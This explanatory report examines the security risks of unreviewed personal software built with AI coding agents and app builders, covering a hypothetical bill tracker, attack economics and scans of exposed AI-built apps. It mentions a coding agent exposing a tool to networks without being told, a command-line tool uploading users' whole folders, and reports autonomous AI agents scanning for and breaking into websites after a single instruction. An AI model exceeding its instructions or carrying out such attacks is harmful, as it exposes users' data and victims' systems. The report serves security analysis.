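# Risks from unreviewed personal software written by AI

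## What unreviewed personal software is and what it can reach

Personal software is a program that someone makes for themselves or a few people they know, and that nobody sells or maintains as a product. Typical examples are a recipe collection, a swimming log and a script that sorts receipts into folders. Making one used to require some programming ability, but AI systems can now write the whole program from a description in ordinary language, and many people who ask for one never look at the code. The software is unreviewed if nobody able to judge the code has read it or tested it for safety before it is used. Experienced programmers also make unreviewed software when they don't read the code.

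People make these programs with two kinds of tool. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, usually runs on the user's computer, where it writes code, runs commands, downloads other people's code and changes files. An app builder, such as Replit or Lovable, is a web service that turns a description into an app and hosts it on the internet.

Reports about AI-written software tend to mix four cases, and the risks differ a good deal between them:

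- A private tool has one user, its maker. Sharma, in *AI and Home-Cooked Software*, describes a one-page compound interest calculator that he built for his own financial planning.
- A shared tool serves family or friends. The example in leerob's *Personal Software* is a tracker for a new baby's sleep and meals, for two parents who had no use for the profiles and subscription tiers of a commercial app.
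- A workplace tool is one that an employee makes for the job. At the company Checkr, the operations team fixed its own quality-checking process this way, according to Lovable's funding announcement of August 2026.
- A published app is open to strangers. WNTD, a fashion app that its founder built on Lovable, has taken on hundreds of thousands of customers, so it is personal only in the way it began.

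A program can move from one case to another with a click. On Lovable, a new project is visible only to its maker and the people she invites. Once she publishes it, anyone with the link can visit unless she restricts access, according to Lovable's documentation. Access by link is therefore Lovable's publishing default, the visibility a published app has if its maker changes nothing.

Most studies cover workplace tools and published apps because companies can count the tools on their own systems and researchers can find published apps by their web addresses. Researchers who looked have found many of these apps open to anyone. They have no similar way to sample scripts on people's laptops. Findings about published apps may still apply to those scripts, but each finding needs a separate argument for why it does.

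### From spreadsheets to vibe coding

People who don't consider themselves programmers have written small programs for decades, especially in spreadsheets, where formulas can run a household's accounts or a department's budget. Researchers call this end-user programming and have long studied the errors that come with it. Spreadsheet authors do stay fairly close to the logic, since they have to write or at least copy each formula. The idea of homemade apps also came before AI could write them. Sharma credits the writer Robin Sloan with comparing an app to a home-cooked meal, and Maggie Appleton with the phrase "barefoot developers" for people who make software outside the industry. According to Sharma, AI changed how quickly people can build such software, and a custom export format or a small dashboard now takes an afternoon.

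Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, gave the new practice its usual name, "vibe coding", in a post on X in February 2025. He advised people to "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it, pasted error messages back to the AI without comment, and when a bug would not go away, asked for random changes until it did. He thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects. In a reply that Willison (2025) reproduced that March, Karpathy wrote that he rarely worked entirely this way and more often still looked at the code.

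The term "vibe coding" soon spread to nearly all programming with AI, which makes statistics about it hard to use. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, uses it only for building an application without looking at the code at all. Many professionals now let AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure, which he calls agentic programming. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, examined 266 academic and industry sources and found that they differ on how much review the practice involves. A figure for "vibe coding" may therefore include teams that read and test everything. Their minimum definition requires only that a person state what she wants in natural language, that a language model write and revise the code, and that she steer it by further requests. A stricter form, which is closer to Karpathy's post and the only one that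 matches unreviewed software, adds that she reads little or none of the code line by line and judges the program mainly by how it behaves.

Fowler recommends the stricter form for disposable programs whose only users are the author and a close group who understand the risks, and he calls it perfect for someone with no programming knowledge who wants an application for her own use. He worries when a program has many users or can get at sensitive information. For private tools, access to sensitive information matters more, because a program with a single user can still hold that user's bank records.

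In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026) describes asking Claude to replace his swimming log app, which was about to disappear. The result was Swim Log, which also tracks gym workouts and estimates calories. In October he added Recipe Box for the family's recipes, and in November he added Capture, which replaced his notes app and paper to-do list. He didn't look at any of the code, but he did set up folders, an account space on GitHub (a service that stores code) and containers on Railway (a service that rents out servers). The apps are private tools, yet they depend on rented servers on the internet, and one of them holds his notes.

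Scheinfeldt has worked on software projects for years, and Sharma builds tools for professional programmers. First-hand accounts of personal software seem to come largely from people like them, who could read the code if they chose to. These accounts are therefore weaker evidence about what happens when a beginner makes personal software.

### How much of it there is

The best figures come from Lovable, which counts the projects its users have started. In November 2025 its chief executive, Anton Osika, put the rate at 100,000 new products a day, as Çıtak (2025) reported in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*. A year later Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company, gave a figure of 1.2 million new projects a week in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*. That is about 170,000 a day, roughly 70 percent more than the year before. By August 2026,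 users had started more than 60 million projects since the launch in November 2024.

Anthropic's customer story *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude* gives a higher figure of over 200,000 projects a day, at a time when the total stood above 50 million. The Next Web reported the same total in June 2026, but with a rate of roughly one million projects a week, or about 143,000 a day. The two rates may not conflict, because Lovable's users start their projects mainly during the working week, and a million projects spread over five days is 200,000 a day. The weekly figure is safer to use.

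Most of these projects are probably not private tools. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) draws on usage data and a user survey. In it, 80 percent of builders described their roles as non-technical, which fits the group this report covers, but eight in ten hoped to earn money from what they had made, and over half said they were building a business. Lovable (2026) describes the median app it hosts as small and low in traffic. The August totals of 900 million monthly visits and 60 million projects average 15 visits per project per month, and the typical project gets fewer, because some projects were never published and a few busy apps must account for a large share of the visits.

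App stores have also grown faster. Nearly 1.3 million new apps appeared on Apple's and Google's stores in the first half of 2026, double the number in the first half of either 2025 or 2024. The count comes from the data firm Sensor Tower, by way of The Atlantic. *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) repeats it as a rise in AI-made apps, but it covers all new apps, however they were written. The doubling after a flat year does suggest that AI is the cause, but the figure doesn't show how many of the makers read their code. It also leaves out software that was never published in these stores.

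Counts of workplace tools are rougher. Coté (2026), in *Here comes the normies*, a talk whose web page also promotes Broadcom's products, reports that staff outside the technical departments at the car-rental company SIXT built about a thousand tools in three months, when the company had expected ten to fifteen a month. Coté also cites more than 4,000 employee-built GPTs at the bank BBVA, but these are versions of ChatGPT set up with instructions and documents, and are quite different from ordinary programs. Lovable says it has reached employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, but one employee at each company would be enough for that. Constantin (2026), in *Now you can have an agent navigate it*, adds that staff often found the service by themselves. Their IT departments may well have learned of the tools after people had begun to rely on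 them.

Nobody can count the programs that never leave a private machine. A tool that someone builds with a coding agent and keeps on her laptop doesn't show up in any app store or on any app builder's servers. The number of such programs could be larger than all the figures above or much smaller.

### A bill tracker and what it can reach

Suppose a household keeps missing due dates on its bills. One member, who has never programmed, asks a coding agent for a program that finds the bills in her email and lists what is due. The agent writes it, then asks her for permission to read her mailbox and for an account with a company that hosts databases. She clicks "allow" on her mail provider's consent screen, and the provider issues a token, a long string of characters that the program uses instead of a password. The agent saves the token in a file beside the code and sets the computer to run the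 program at two o'clock every night. The next morning the list is right, and she never opens any of the files.

From then on, the same thing happens every night:

1. The computer's scheduler starts the program, with nobody present.
2. The program presents the token and fetches the day's messages.
3. It picks out the ones that look like bills and extracts the payee, the amount and the due date.
4. It stores these in the hosted database, using a second key.
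5. A small page on her phone and her partner's shows the list from the database.

The tracker needs perhaps a dozen messages a month, but in this example its token gives access to the whole mailbox, including years of letters, payslips, medical test results, and messages from people who never agreed to that access. Under the principle security engineers call least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A narrower permission might have been enough for the tracker, but nobody in this example was in a position to ask for one.

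The token and the database key are credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a program act on an account. Anyone who copies a credential can usually do whatever it allows, from anywhere, until somebody cancels it. Even a token that only permits reading a mailbox can give a thief access to accounts the tracker never touches, because many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent by email. The thief can request a reset at a shop or a social network and then open the link. A second check, such as a code from a phone app, can stop this.

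The tracker's program runs at home, behind an ordinary router that blocks most connections from outside. Its database is hosted elsewhere, at an address on the public internet, and accepts requests from any machine that passes its access control, the checks on who may read or change which data. Many hosted databases use row-level security for this, with rules that set which records each visitor may see. If the coding agent never wrote the rules, or wrote them too loosely, a stranger who finds the address may be able to read the household's bills, even though the list on the phone looks the same as it would with correct rules.

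A flaw of that sort is a vulnerability, meaning it lets someone do what the program's owner did not intend to allow. The tracker can also go wrong without an outsider. If the electricity company redesigns its emails, the program may skip them and leave the bills off its list without warning. Because it runs on a schedule, it repeats the mistake every night until somebody notices, probably when a reminder letter comes. As long as the tracker only reads emails and lists bills, the cost is a late fee. If its maker later asks the agent to make it pay the bills too, the same kind of mistake can cause a wrong payment.

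The tracker also contains code that neither she nor the AI wrote. Programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code by other people for common jobs such as connecting to a mail server, and one package often requires several more. If a package has a vulnerability, so does every program that uses the affected part.

Sharma makes the best case for not worrying much about private tools. He argues that the security risk changes when a tool runs locally on personal data with no external access, and that when a personal tool breaks, only its owner is affected. This seems right for his interest calculator, which holds no credentials and connects to nothing, so even bad code in it could do little beyond getting a sum wrong. The bill tracker fails to meet almost every part of his condition, although it is also a small program for one household. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to a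 program's risk, and it is more useful to ask what the program connects to. Connecting programs to other services is also getting easier. Lovable went from no formal integrations to nearly a hundred in six months.

### What review, testing and maintenance would add

In a professional team, someone would work out which data the tracker needs and choose the narrowest permission that provides it before anyone wrote code. A second programmer would then read the code before it went into use, checking for problems that do not show on the screen, such as a token in a file that other programs can open, a database with no access rules, or a package that nobody has maintained for years.

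Testing comes next. A tester deliberately does things the owner would never think of doing, such as signing in as one person and asking for another person's records, or feeding the program an email containing a fake bill for minus four hundred dollars. The maker of the bill tracker only tried it out and saw that it worked. This fits the stricter form of vibe coding that Siddeeq and colleagues define, in which people accept a program because of what they see it do. Trying a program out catches many ordinary mistakes, but it is close to useless against vulnerabilities, because they depend on actions that wouldn't occur to the owner.

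freeCodeCamp's *How to Use Lovable Responsibly* advises beginners to test who can sign in and what each user may do, check what users type into the app, and review the code the AI has written. Someone who can't read code can't review it herself, but she can ask the AI to do it. Some services also check without being asked. Lovable, for example, runs automatic and scheduled security scans. So an app that no competent person has read may still have passed an automated check, which has some value. A scan can flag a database table that has no access rules, but it can't determine whether the brother-in-law is supposed to see the bills. A company's own certification doesn't show that an app built with its product is secure, either. Lovable says its security and privacy commitments cover the platform and not the apps that people build on it.

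Maintenance is what personal software most often lacks. In 2026 Lovable's security team found a vulnerability in TanStack Start, the framework the company uses for new projects. The team reported it to the framework's maintainers and put firewall rules in front of the apps it hosts while the maintainers prepared a fix, so those customers were protected without doing anything. Someone running the same framework on her own computer would have had to hear about the flaw, understand that it affected her and install the new version. Professional teams assign someone to track and install security updates, replace old credentials, keep backups and check whether last night's run succeeded. The bill tracker has only its maker, who may not know that these jobs exist.

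Nobody is in charge of switching the program off, either. Lovable warns its business customers about forgotten projects that stay "published, connected to data, and unowned", and it sells large companies a feature that removes them. A household has no such feature. If the family goes back to a paper calendar, the program still runs at two every night and the old bills stay in the database. The token may still give access to the mailbox until somebody revokes it.

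## Arguments about whether many small programs are safer than a few large ones

Personal software doesn't have the reviewers and maintainers of a good commercial product, but it also isn't running as millions of identical copies. A criminal who finds a flaw in a popular mail program can use it against everyone who runs that program, while a flaw in one household's bill tracker exposes only that household. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier argues in CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that this difference could eventually help defenders more than attackers.

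### Schneier's case for instant software

Schneier uses "instant software" to mean programs that an AI writes on demand for a particular person, organisation or network, and that the user may delete after one use. Outside attackers usually can't get a copy of the code, so they can't search it for flaws. The code also varies between users, so an attacker who puts effort into finding a flaw can use it against few systems, whereas a flaw in common software can be used against every system that shares it. Deleting a program also removes its flaws.

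Schneier adds that AI tools for finding flaws are more useful to defenders than to attackers, because a defender who patches a flaw removes it permanently. In his optimistic version of the future, AI checks code while writing it and keeps scanning networks afterwards for anything it missed. New software, including instant software, would be well protected, but old software that nobody can update would not.

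Schneier qualifies nearly all of this. He expects a lot of instant software to stay on networks for a long time, and attackers to download and study any of it that people upload to shared tool libraries. In April 2026 he called such software "generally filled with vulnerabilities", and blamed both the AI and users who don't understand security. He also lists five unknowns: how well AI will find flaws in programs whose source code it can't see, how much better it will get at writing secure code, how fast it can produce reliable patches, how plentiful and subtle the remaining flaws are, and whether attackers can manipulate the defending AI. He is describing a possible future, so his premises still need to be checked against the tools people run now.

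### When attackers can't see the code

Obscurity protects a script on a laptop fairly well if the script accepts no connections, because a stranger can't download or probe it. But if a tool has a public address, an attacker can send it requests and study the replies without seeing the code. The bill tracker is exposed this way through its hosted database, even though its program runs at home. A coding agent can also make a tool reachable without being told to, by letting the tool's web page accept connections from every network the computer is on.

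Attackers can find addresses with little effort. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of an attack that an AI agent ran in May 2026 after a single instruction from its operator. The agent used FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, to look for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, one of which was vulnerable. A search by product name wouldn't find a homemade tool, but apps on the same app builder often share part of their web address. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security firm RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible assets from such services.

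An attacker may even be able to guess the flaws in code without seeing it. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six AI models generate web apps and ran two automatic scanners over the code. For each model, they recorded which flaws tended to accompany which visible features, such as a login form or a file upload. They then used this table to predict the flaws of new apps from their visible features alone. At least one predicted flaw matched a flaw the scanner reported in 69 percent of apps with one scanner and 73 percent with the other, compared with 10 and 20 percent for random lists of the same length.

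Building the table took few generated apps, as accuracy levelled off after about 20. But a prediction counted as correct if it matched a scanner's warning, which does not show that an attacker could break into the app. When the researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand, 82 percent from one scanner and 74 percent from the other were real insecure patterns. The method also needs an app with many visible features and a good guess at which model wrote it, so it would be of little use against a script with no web page.

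### Different programs with the same mistakes

The same experiment counts against diversity, because its predictions only work if a model repeats the same flaws. The repeated flaws vary between models. When Kordonsky and colleagues used another model's table, the share of flaws they predicted fell by an average of 16 percentage points with one of the scanners. Programs would therefore be somewhat more varied if people used several models instead of one, though much of the table still applies across models.

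Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, studied programs closer to private tools. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts: one that copies product prices from a web page, one that sends form emails to a list of people, and one that sorts new files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 kinds of flaw after merging duplicates. Nine kinds appeared in code from all three models, and 14 appeared in code from at least two.

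This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers told Claude Code to list at most five flaws per script, and it listed five for every script, so the limit determined the count. A single reviewer may also look for the same flaws in every script. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand, and they range from serious problems to missing timeouts and unused code. Several of the attacks also require a stranger to control what the script reads, such as the list of email recipients, which the owner usually controls on a private machine. The bill tracker, however, reads whatever anyone sends to the mailbox.

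Even when programs do repeat the same mistake, they are harder to attack all at once than programs that share code. If 10,000 programs each have their own badly written login, an attacker knows where to look but still has to work on each one. An attacker who discovers an unsafe default setting at a host can get into all 10,000 apps that depend on it. The host can also protect them all at once, as Lovable did with its firewall rules for the TanStack Start flaw. A fully independent tool isn't exposed to flaws in other people's code, but it doesn't receive their fixes either.

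Sam Saffron, a programmer at the forum software company Discourse, describes another drawback of diversity in *The age of personalized software*. In November 2025 he had AI rewrite the window that his Linux desktop shows when he shares his screen. The new version worked perfectly for him, but he kept it private because he is no expert in its programming language and thought it unfair to ask the project's busy maintainer to spend hours checking machine-written code for security problems. He says such software both scares and delights him. He proposes that projects provide good tests and automatic code checks, so that agents write more conventional code that a human is more likely to approve. Schneier counts variety as a defence, but Saffron wants less of it because unusual code is harder to review.

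### Programs that outlive their use

Schneier's premise that these programs are short-lived is his most plausible one for a program that does one calculation, but it fits the personal tools people describe much less well. A swimming log, a recipe box and a bill tracker are useful because they collect records over time, so their owners have good reason to keep them. Deleting a program may not remove the risk, because a token like the bill tracker's can still work after the code is gone.

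Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, found a Chrome extension with fewer than 1,000 users that fetched instructions from its developer's web domain on how to change the pages its users visited. The domain's registration had lapsed, which made the extension more dangerous without any change to its code. Whoever registered the domain next could have sent their own instructions to every user's browser, for instance to alter what users saw on their bank's website.

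### What an attack costs and what it earns

Most people neglect security precautions, yet most escape regular harm. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains this through the attacker's budget. A criminal who is after money needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its cost. That average has to include the failed attempts, and the cost has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) has a version of the condition that takes in the defence as well. If a successful attack brings in *b*, an attempt costs *c*, and the defence blocks it with probability *p*, then attacking pays when

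*b* × (1 − *p*) > *c*

Many attacks that are easy to carry out once are unprofitable on a large scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing that a bank password is the name of the user's dog. The guess may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

Carlini and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why criminals have mostly ignored small programs. An attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. They estimate that if the preparation costs even a thousand dollars, an attacker needs several thousand possible victims to expect any profit. Evidence from real attacks fits this explanation. In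 *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested their model on two million attack signatures and found that mass attackers prefer easy flaws, tend to use one per version of a program, and are slow to adopt new ones.

AI makes attacks cheaper to prepare. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make small and badly maintained programs worth attacking, partly as a way into more sensitive systems. Three sets of figures show how far the cost has fallen.

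Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them severe. The AI's work cost $270, and the researchers judged that such attacks weren't yet profitable. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic's fellows programme, ran GPT-5 in simulation on 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It found two exploitable flaws, and the simulated thefts brought in $109 more on average than they cost. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker used one of the flaws to take about $1,000.

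The latest figures come from real crimes. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 unprotected control panels for a system in which AI agents try to break into whatever target the user names. All of the panels were probably used for malicious purposes. *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) reports from a Reuters investigation that one hacker used such agents against over 1,200 websites from late September 2026 and broke into those of more than 100 companies. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) gives the costs and adds that some users typed little more than "fetch credit cards".

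| Source | Targets | Cost per target | Cost per success | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Browser extensions | $1.35 | About $14, without the human checking | A confirmed flaw |
| Xiao and colleagues | Smart contracts | $1.22 | $1,738 | A profitable simulated theft |
| Sanabria | Websites | $4.17 | About $50 | A real break-in |

None of these targets was a household's private tool. The extensions and contracts had code that anyone could read, the contracts held money directly, and the websites belonged to businesses, many of them online shops. Still, the break-ins weaken the argument for diversity. According to Sanabria, the criminals left the AI to work out how to attack each site from scratch. An attack like that doesn't depend on other sites running the same code, so being unique is no protection from it. The remaining protection is the attacker's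 cost, since at $4.17 an attempt and one success in twelve, a break-in has to bring in more than $50 on average to be profitable.

A program's rarity still deters attackers who reuse a known flaw. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes how the agent in Unit 42's log gave up on Langflow, noting "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0", and began comparing how widely other products were used. Human attackers have also chosen popular targets because they lacked time. In 2016 two criminals obtained over 100,000 working logins to private code repositories, ranked the owners by the popularity of their websites, and attacked Uber. They used only one other login before their arrest. A household would have been near the bottom of that ranking, but attackers who use agents can get much further down the list.

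Attackers still have to turn access into money. Herley points out that banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on, and he cites reports that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. But he was writing before AI could read a victim's mail. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, an energy company whose mail is now a public research collection, and it correctly identified one man's affair with a colleague, which an attacker could use for blackmail. Running the model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person, and the price was already falling. The bill tracker's token gives access to the same kind of mailbox.

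*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that cheap searches for flaws help defenders too. A flaw that an AI finds cheaply may also be worth nothing to a criminal. The owner even has one cost advantage, because she needs to check only her own tool, while the attacker paid for about twelve attempts per success. But she has to know that she should check it, and then get the flaw fixed. Schneier's optimistic future depends on somebody or something doing this routinely. An app builder can do it for the apps it hosts, but on a private laptop the coding agent would probably have to do it without being asked.

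### An invented example with 10,000 tools

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 households each run one AI-written tool, each tool has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs its owner $500. The expected total loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $500, or $50,000 a year, whether the tools fail separately or together.

What changes is the spread around that average. If the failures are independent, about 100 tools fail each year, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from the average) is

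500 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4,975 dollars

The total then falls between $40,000 and $60,000 in about 19 years out of 20. Now suppose that all the tools depend on one host, and that a fault there makes all of them fail or none. In 99 years out of 100 the loss is zero, and in the remaining year it is $5 million. The standard deviation becomes

5,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 497,500 dollars

which is a hundred times larger. Most real groups of tools would be somewhere in between, but a little sharing goes a long way. If the correlation between any two tools' failures is only 0.01, the standard deviation is already about $50,000, as large as the expected loss itself.

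An insurer would need to charge about $5 per tool to cover the average loss, whether failures were independent or had a shared cause. A modest reserve would be enough for independent failures, but a shared cause would require $5 million on hand, or else a cap on payouts, an exclusion for failures of the host, or insurance for the insurer itself. Past claims would be a poor guide to the risk, because even with the shared fault the insurer would have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim.

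A platform often controls the shared cause. It can lower the risk of all 10,000 tools by correcting one default setting, and it can keep a bad update from reaching most of them by releasing each change to a few hundred first. Correlation hardly matters to an individual owner, who has a 1 percent chance of losing $500 whether or not other people's tools vary. She can reduce her risk by giving her own tool less access, or by shutting it down properly when she stops using it.

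The example keeps the chance of failure at 1 percent throughout, but real attackers would change it. They have more reason to look for a flaw that 10,000 tools share than for a flaw in one tool, so sharing can raise the expected loss as well as the spread of losses. This is the strongest part of Schneier's argument about diversity, but it weakens as attacking each tool from scratch takes less effort.

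### What only measurement can settle

How much protection obscurity gives depends on how many personal tools strangers can reach and what they can read or change in them. To judge how much diversity helps, researchers need to know how often the same flaw appears in apps made by different people, and whether it comes from the model, a template or a host's default settings. They also need to know how long tools keep running, and tokens keep working, after their owners lose interest. Researchers will have the most trouble finding out how often criminals attack such small targets, because a household that loses $500 is unlikely to publish a report. Outsiders could study the Cairn attacks only because the attackers had left their own control panels open.

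## Internet scans of published AI-built apps

Since late 2025, several security companies have tried to count the AI-built apps that strangers can open and to find out what those apps expose. Their scans cover tens or hundreds of thousands of apps. Some of the best-known figures are easy to misread, because an app that anyone can open may contain nothing sensitive.

### How an outside scan works

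The researchers first need a list of addresses. App builders usually host their customers' apps under one domain, which makes the addresses fairly easy to find. For example, every app published with Grok gets an address ending in grok.me. The researchers then open each address without an account or an invitation and record whether the app loads or asks them to sign in. Finally, they classify what appears on the screen, mostly with software and partly by hand.

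A scan can't show whether an app is open by mistake. A shop's landing page is supposed to be open, and the app builder Base44 said the owners of two apps on one company's list of exposed apps had deliberately made them public. Researchers shouldn't sign in to other people's apps or try to delete records there, as a criminal might, so they usually can't say how many open apps would let a visitor make changes. A scan also doesn't show whether anyone else has looked at an open app.

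Most importantly, scans miss private tools, including apps their makers never published. The results matter most for people who build an app for themselves and then publish it, perhaps because that is the easiest way to open it on a phone or show it to a partner.

### RedAccess and the 5,000 apps

The Israeli company RedAccess published its results in May 2026. It had been studying "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without their company's approval, for its customers. Its researchers found thousands of apps by searching Google and Bing for the domains where Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify host them, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data On the Open*. The company counted about 380,000 publicly accessible assets, which include apps, databases and other infrastructure.

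Reports differ on what was wrong with about 5,000 of the apps. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* says that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED describes more than 5,000 apps with virtually no security, of which close to 2,000 seemed to reveal private data. The OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security*, an AI-written summary for the organisation's incident monitor, says that over 5,000 apps exposed sensitive data.

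RedAccess's report, *The Shadow Builders*, fits WIRED's version better. According to the summary in The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal About the Limits of Most Security* (2026), roughly 5,000 of the assets looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data. That is about 40 percent, the same share that RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, gave WIRED. So the 5,000 were probably apps that looked like company property and had little or no access control. Some asked visitors to sign in but accepted any email address.

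The 2,000 apps are about 0.5 percent of the 380,000 assets, but this is not the rate at which AI-built apps leak, because many of the assets were never meant to be private and some weren't apps. The company also seems to have looked closely only at assets that appeared corporate, which makes its count an especially poor guide to personal software. A family budget among the other 375,000 would probably not have been counted.

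One personal app also turned up, a planner for a couple's holiday in Belgium that showed their hotel and dinner reservations to anyone who found it. This finding is the closest to the subject of this report, because a tool shared by two people had become a published app. The harm was probably small, although a stranger could have learned where the couple would be on a given evening and guessed that their home was empty. This single anecdote doesn't show how many such planners there are.

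Journalists at Axios and WIRED opened several of the exposed apps, so the basic finding is sound. The companies behind the app-building tools had more trouble checking it. Lovable and Base44 told Axios that RedAccess had not given them the apps' addresses, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, complained that RedAccess gave only 24 hours' notice before going to the press. Some of the apps that Axios had viewed were no longer public a few days later.

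### Claroc's count of Grok apps

The security company Claroc published a more systematic scan on 10 November 2026. It covers apps that people made with Grok Build, the app builder that SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) launched in its AI, Grok, on 28 July. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports a separate problem with the company's command-line tool, also called Grok Build, which could upload a user's entire folder to the company's servers.

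Claroc identified 43,601 names under grok.me and tried 43,551 of them, according to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026). Of the 37,571 apps still online, 35,578 (94.7 percent) opened without sign-in, and the other 1,993 returned an error requiring visitors to identify themselves.

Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages. Claroc estimated that about one in ten contained sensitive or internal information, and that 650 to 800 held private data. It rated the material in about 2 percent as high or critical in severity. The estimate of 650 to 800 is extrapolated from a sample, as KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) points out, so it is less certain than the count of open apps.

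The figures "94.7 percent open" and "about 2 percent sensitive" describe the same apps. Of every 1,000 live apps on Claroc's list, about 947 open without sign-in. Around 95 of those hold something sensitive or internal, and between 17 and 21 hold private data. The 2 percent figure is the share of open apps that hold private data. Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) rightly warns that the 35,578 apps did not all contain confidential data, and that visitors couldn't necessarily change what was in them.

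Someone about to put her bank records into a Grok app would want to know what share of the apps that hold private data are open, which the 2 percent figure doesn't measure. Claroc couldn't look inside the 1,993 closed apps, but even if all of them held private data, the list would contain at most about 2,800 such apps, of which 650 to 800 were open. So at least about a quarter of the apps with private data were open to anyone. The true share is likely higher, because some of the closed apps must have been trivial and held no private data.

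The figure of 94.7 percent could be too high for two reasons. The open and closed apps add up exactly to the live ones, so Claroc appears to have counted every app as open unless Grok's own barrier stopped the visitor. An app that loads and then shows its own login page would count as open. The list may also underrepresent closed apps, because it contains only names that somebody had looked up, and people visit an app less when only its maker can open it. The share can't be extended to all Grok projects, because their total number is unknown.

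Most of the examples Claroc picked out come from workplaces. They include a roster of more than 3,500 hospital employees, a clinical briefing on an intensive care patient, and a timesheet app that sent 18 passwords in plain text to every visitor's browser. *Grok-Apps offen* (Januschewsky, 2026) adds a fire brigade's shift plan. Staff at SpaceXSI and its sister company X had made 24 of the open apps, including a sales map with 594 customer accounts. Claroc also traced apps to 30 other organisations, 26 of which have more than 1,000 employees.

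These organisations don't fit the usual picture of a careless amateur, and some surely employ people who could have checked the apps. The calculators and games may be closer to personal software, but there is little to report when a calculator is publicly accessible.

### How strangers found the addresses

Many people treat an obscure link like a password, and Grok's naming encourages this. About half of the names were four random words, according to Januschewsky. Nobody could guess many of those, but Claroc could find them without guessing.

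Before a browser can load a page, it has to look up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to find the machine it belongs to. Some companies collect these lookups in searchable archives known as passive DNS, which security researchers use to trace attacks and phishing sites. Once someone opens an app, its name can enter such an archive, even if the maker sent the link to only one person. Anyone with access to the archive can then search for every name that ends in grok.me.

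Claroc had used the same method a few weeks earlier on Muse, an AI agent from Meta. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Claroc found over 6,800 shared conversations by querying a commercial archive. Muse put each conversation's title into its name, so anyone could tell from the list alone what people had been discussing. The conversations included a loan application and a company's holiday schedule with the employees' names.

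DNS handles only the name of the machine, so anything after the first single slash in a link stays out of the archives. A host could therefore prevent this leak by moving the random words after that slash. The link would still not be a good substitute for access control, because people forward links and search engines sometimes index them.

Passive DNS can also reveal some tools that nobody published as apps. The bill tracker's hosted database has a domain name, which the phone looks up whenever someone in the household opens the list. If the hosting company gives each customer's database its own name, as many do, a stranger could find that name in a passive DNS archive. The database's access rules determine whether the stranger could then read the bills.

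### The preselected option and SpaceXSI's reply

When someone publishes a Grok app, she can choose who has access: "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" or "Only you". In the paid account that Claroc tested, the first option was selected by default, so a user who didn't change it gave access to anyone who had the link.

SpaceXSI answered that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that employees' accounts start with "Only you". Claroc agrees that, strictly speaking, nobody publishes an app by accident, but argues that extra clicks protect no one if the last screen has open access selected. Claroc's argument is stronger, because a person can intend to publish an app to her family without intending to publish it to the world.

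Januschewsky, a consultant who openly dislikes Grok and its owner, asks how 24 staff apps could be open if employees' accounts default to "Only you". He concludes that either the staff shared confidential plans on purpose or the company's description of the default is wrong. But the company may also have introduced the stricter default after some of the apps went online, or employees may have used personal accounts. In any of these cases, people at the company that makes the tool would still have left internal documents in the open.

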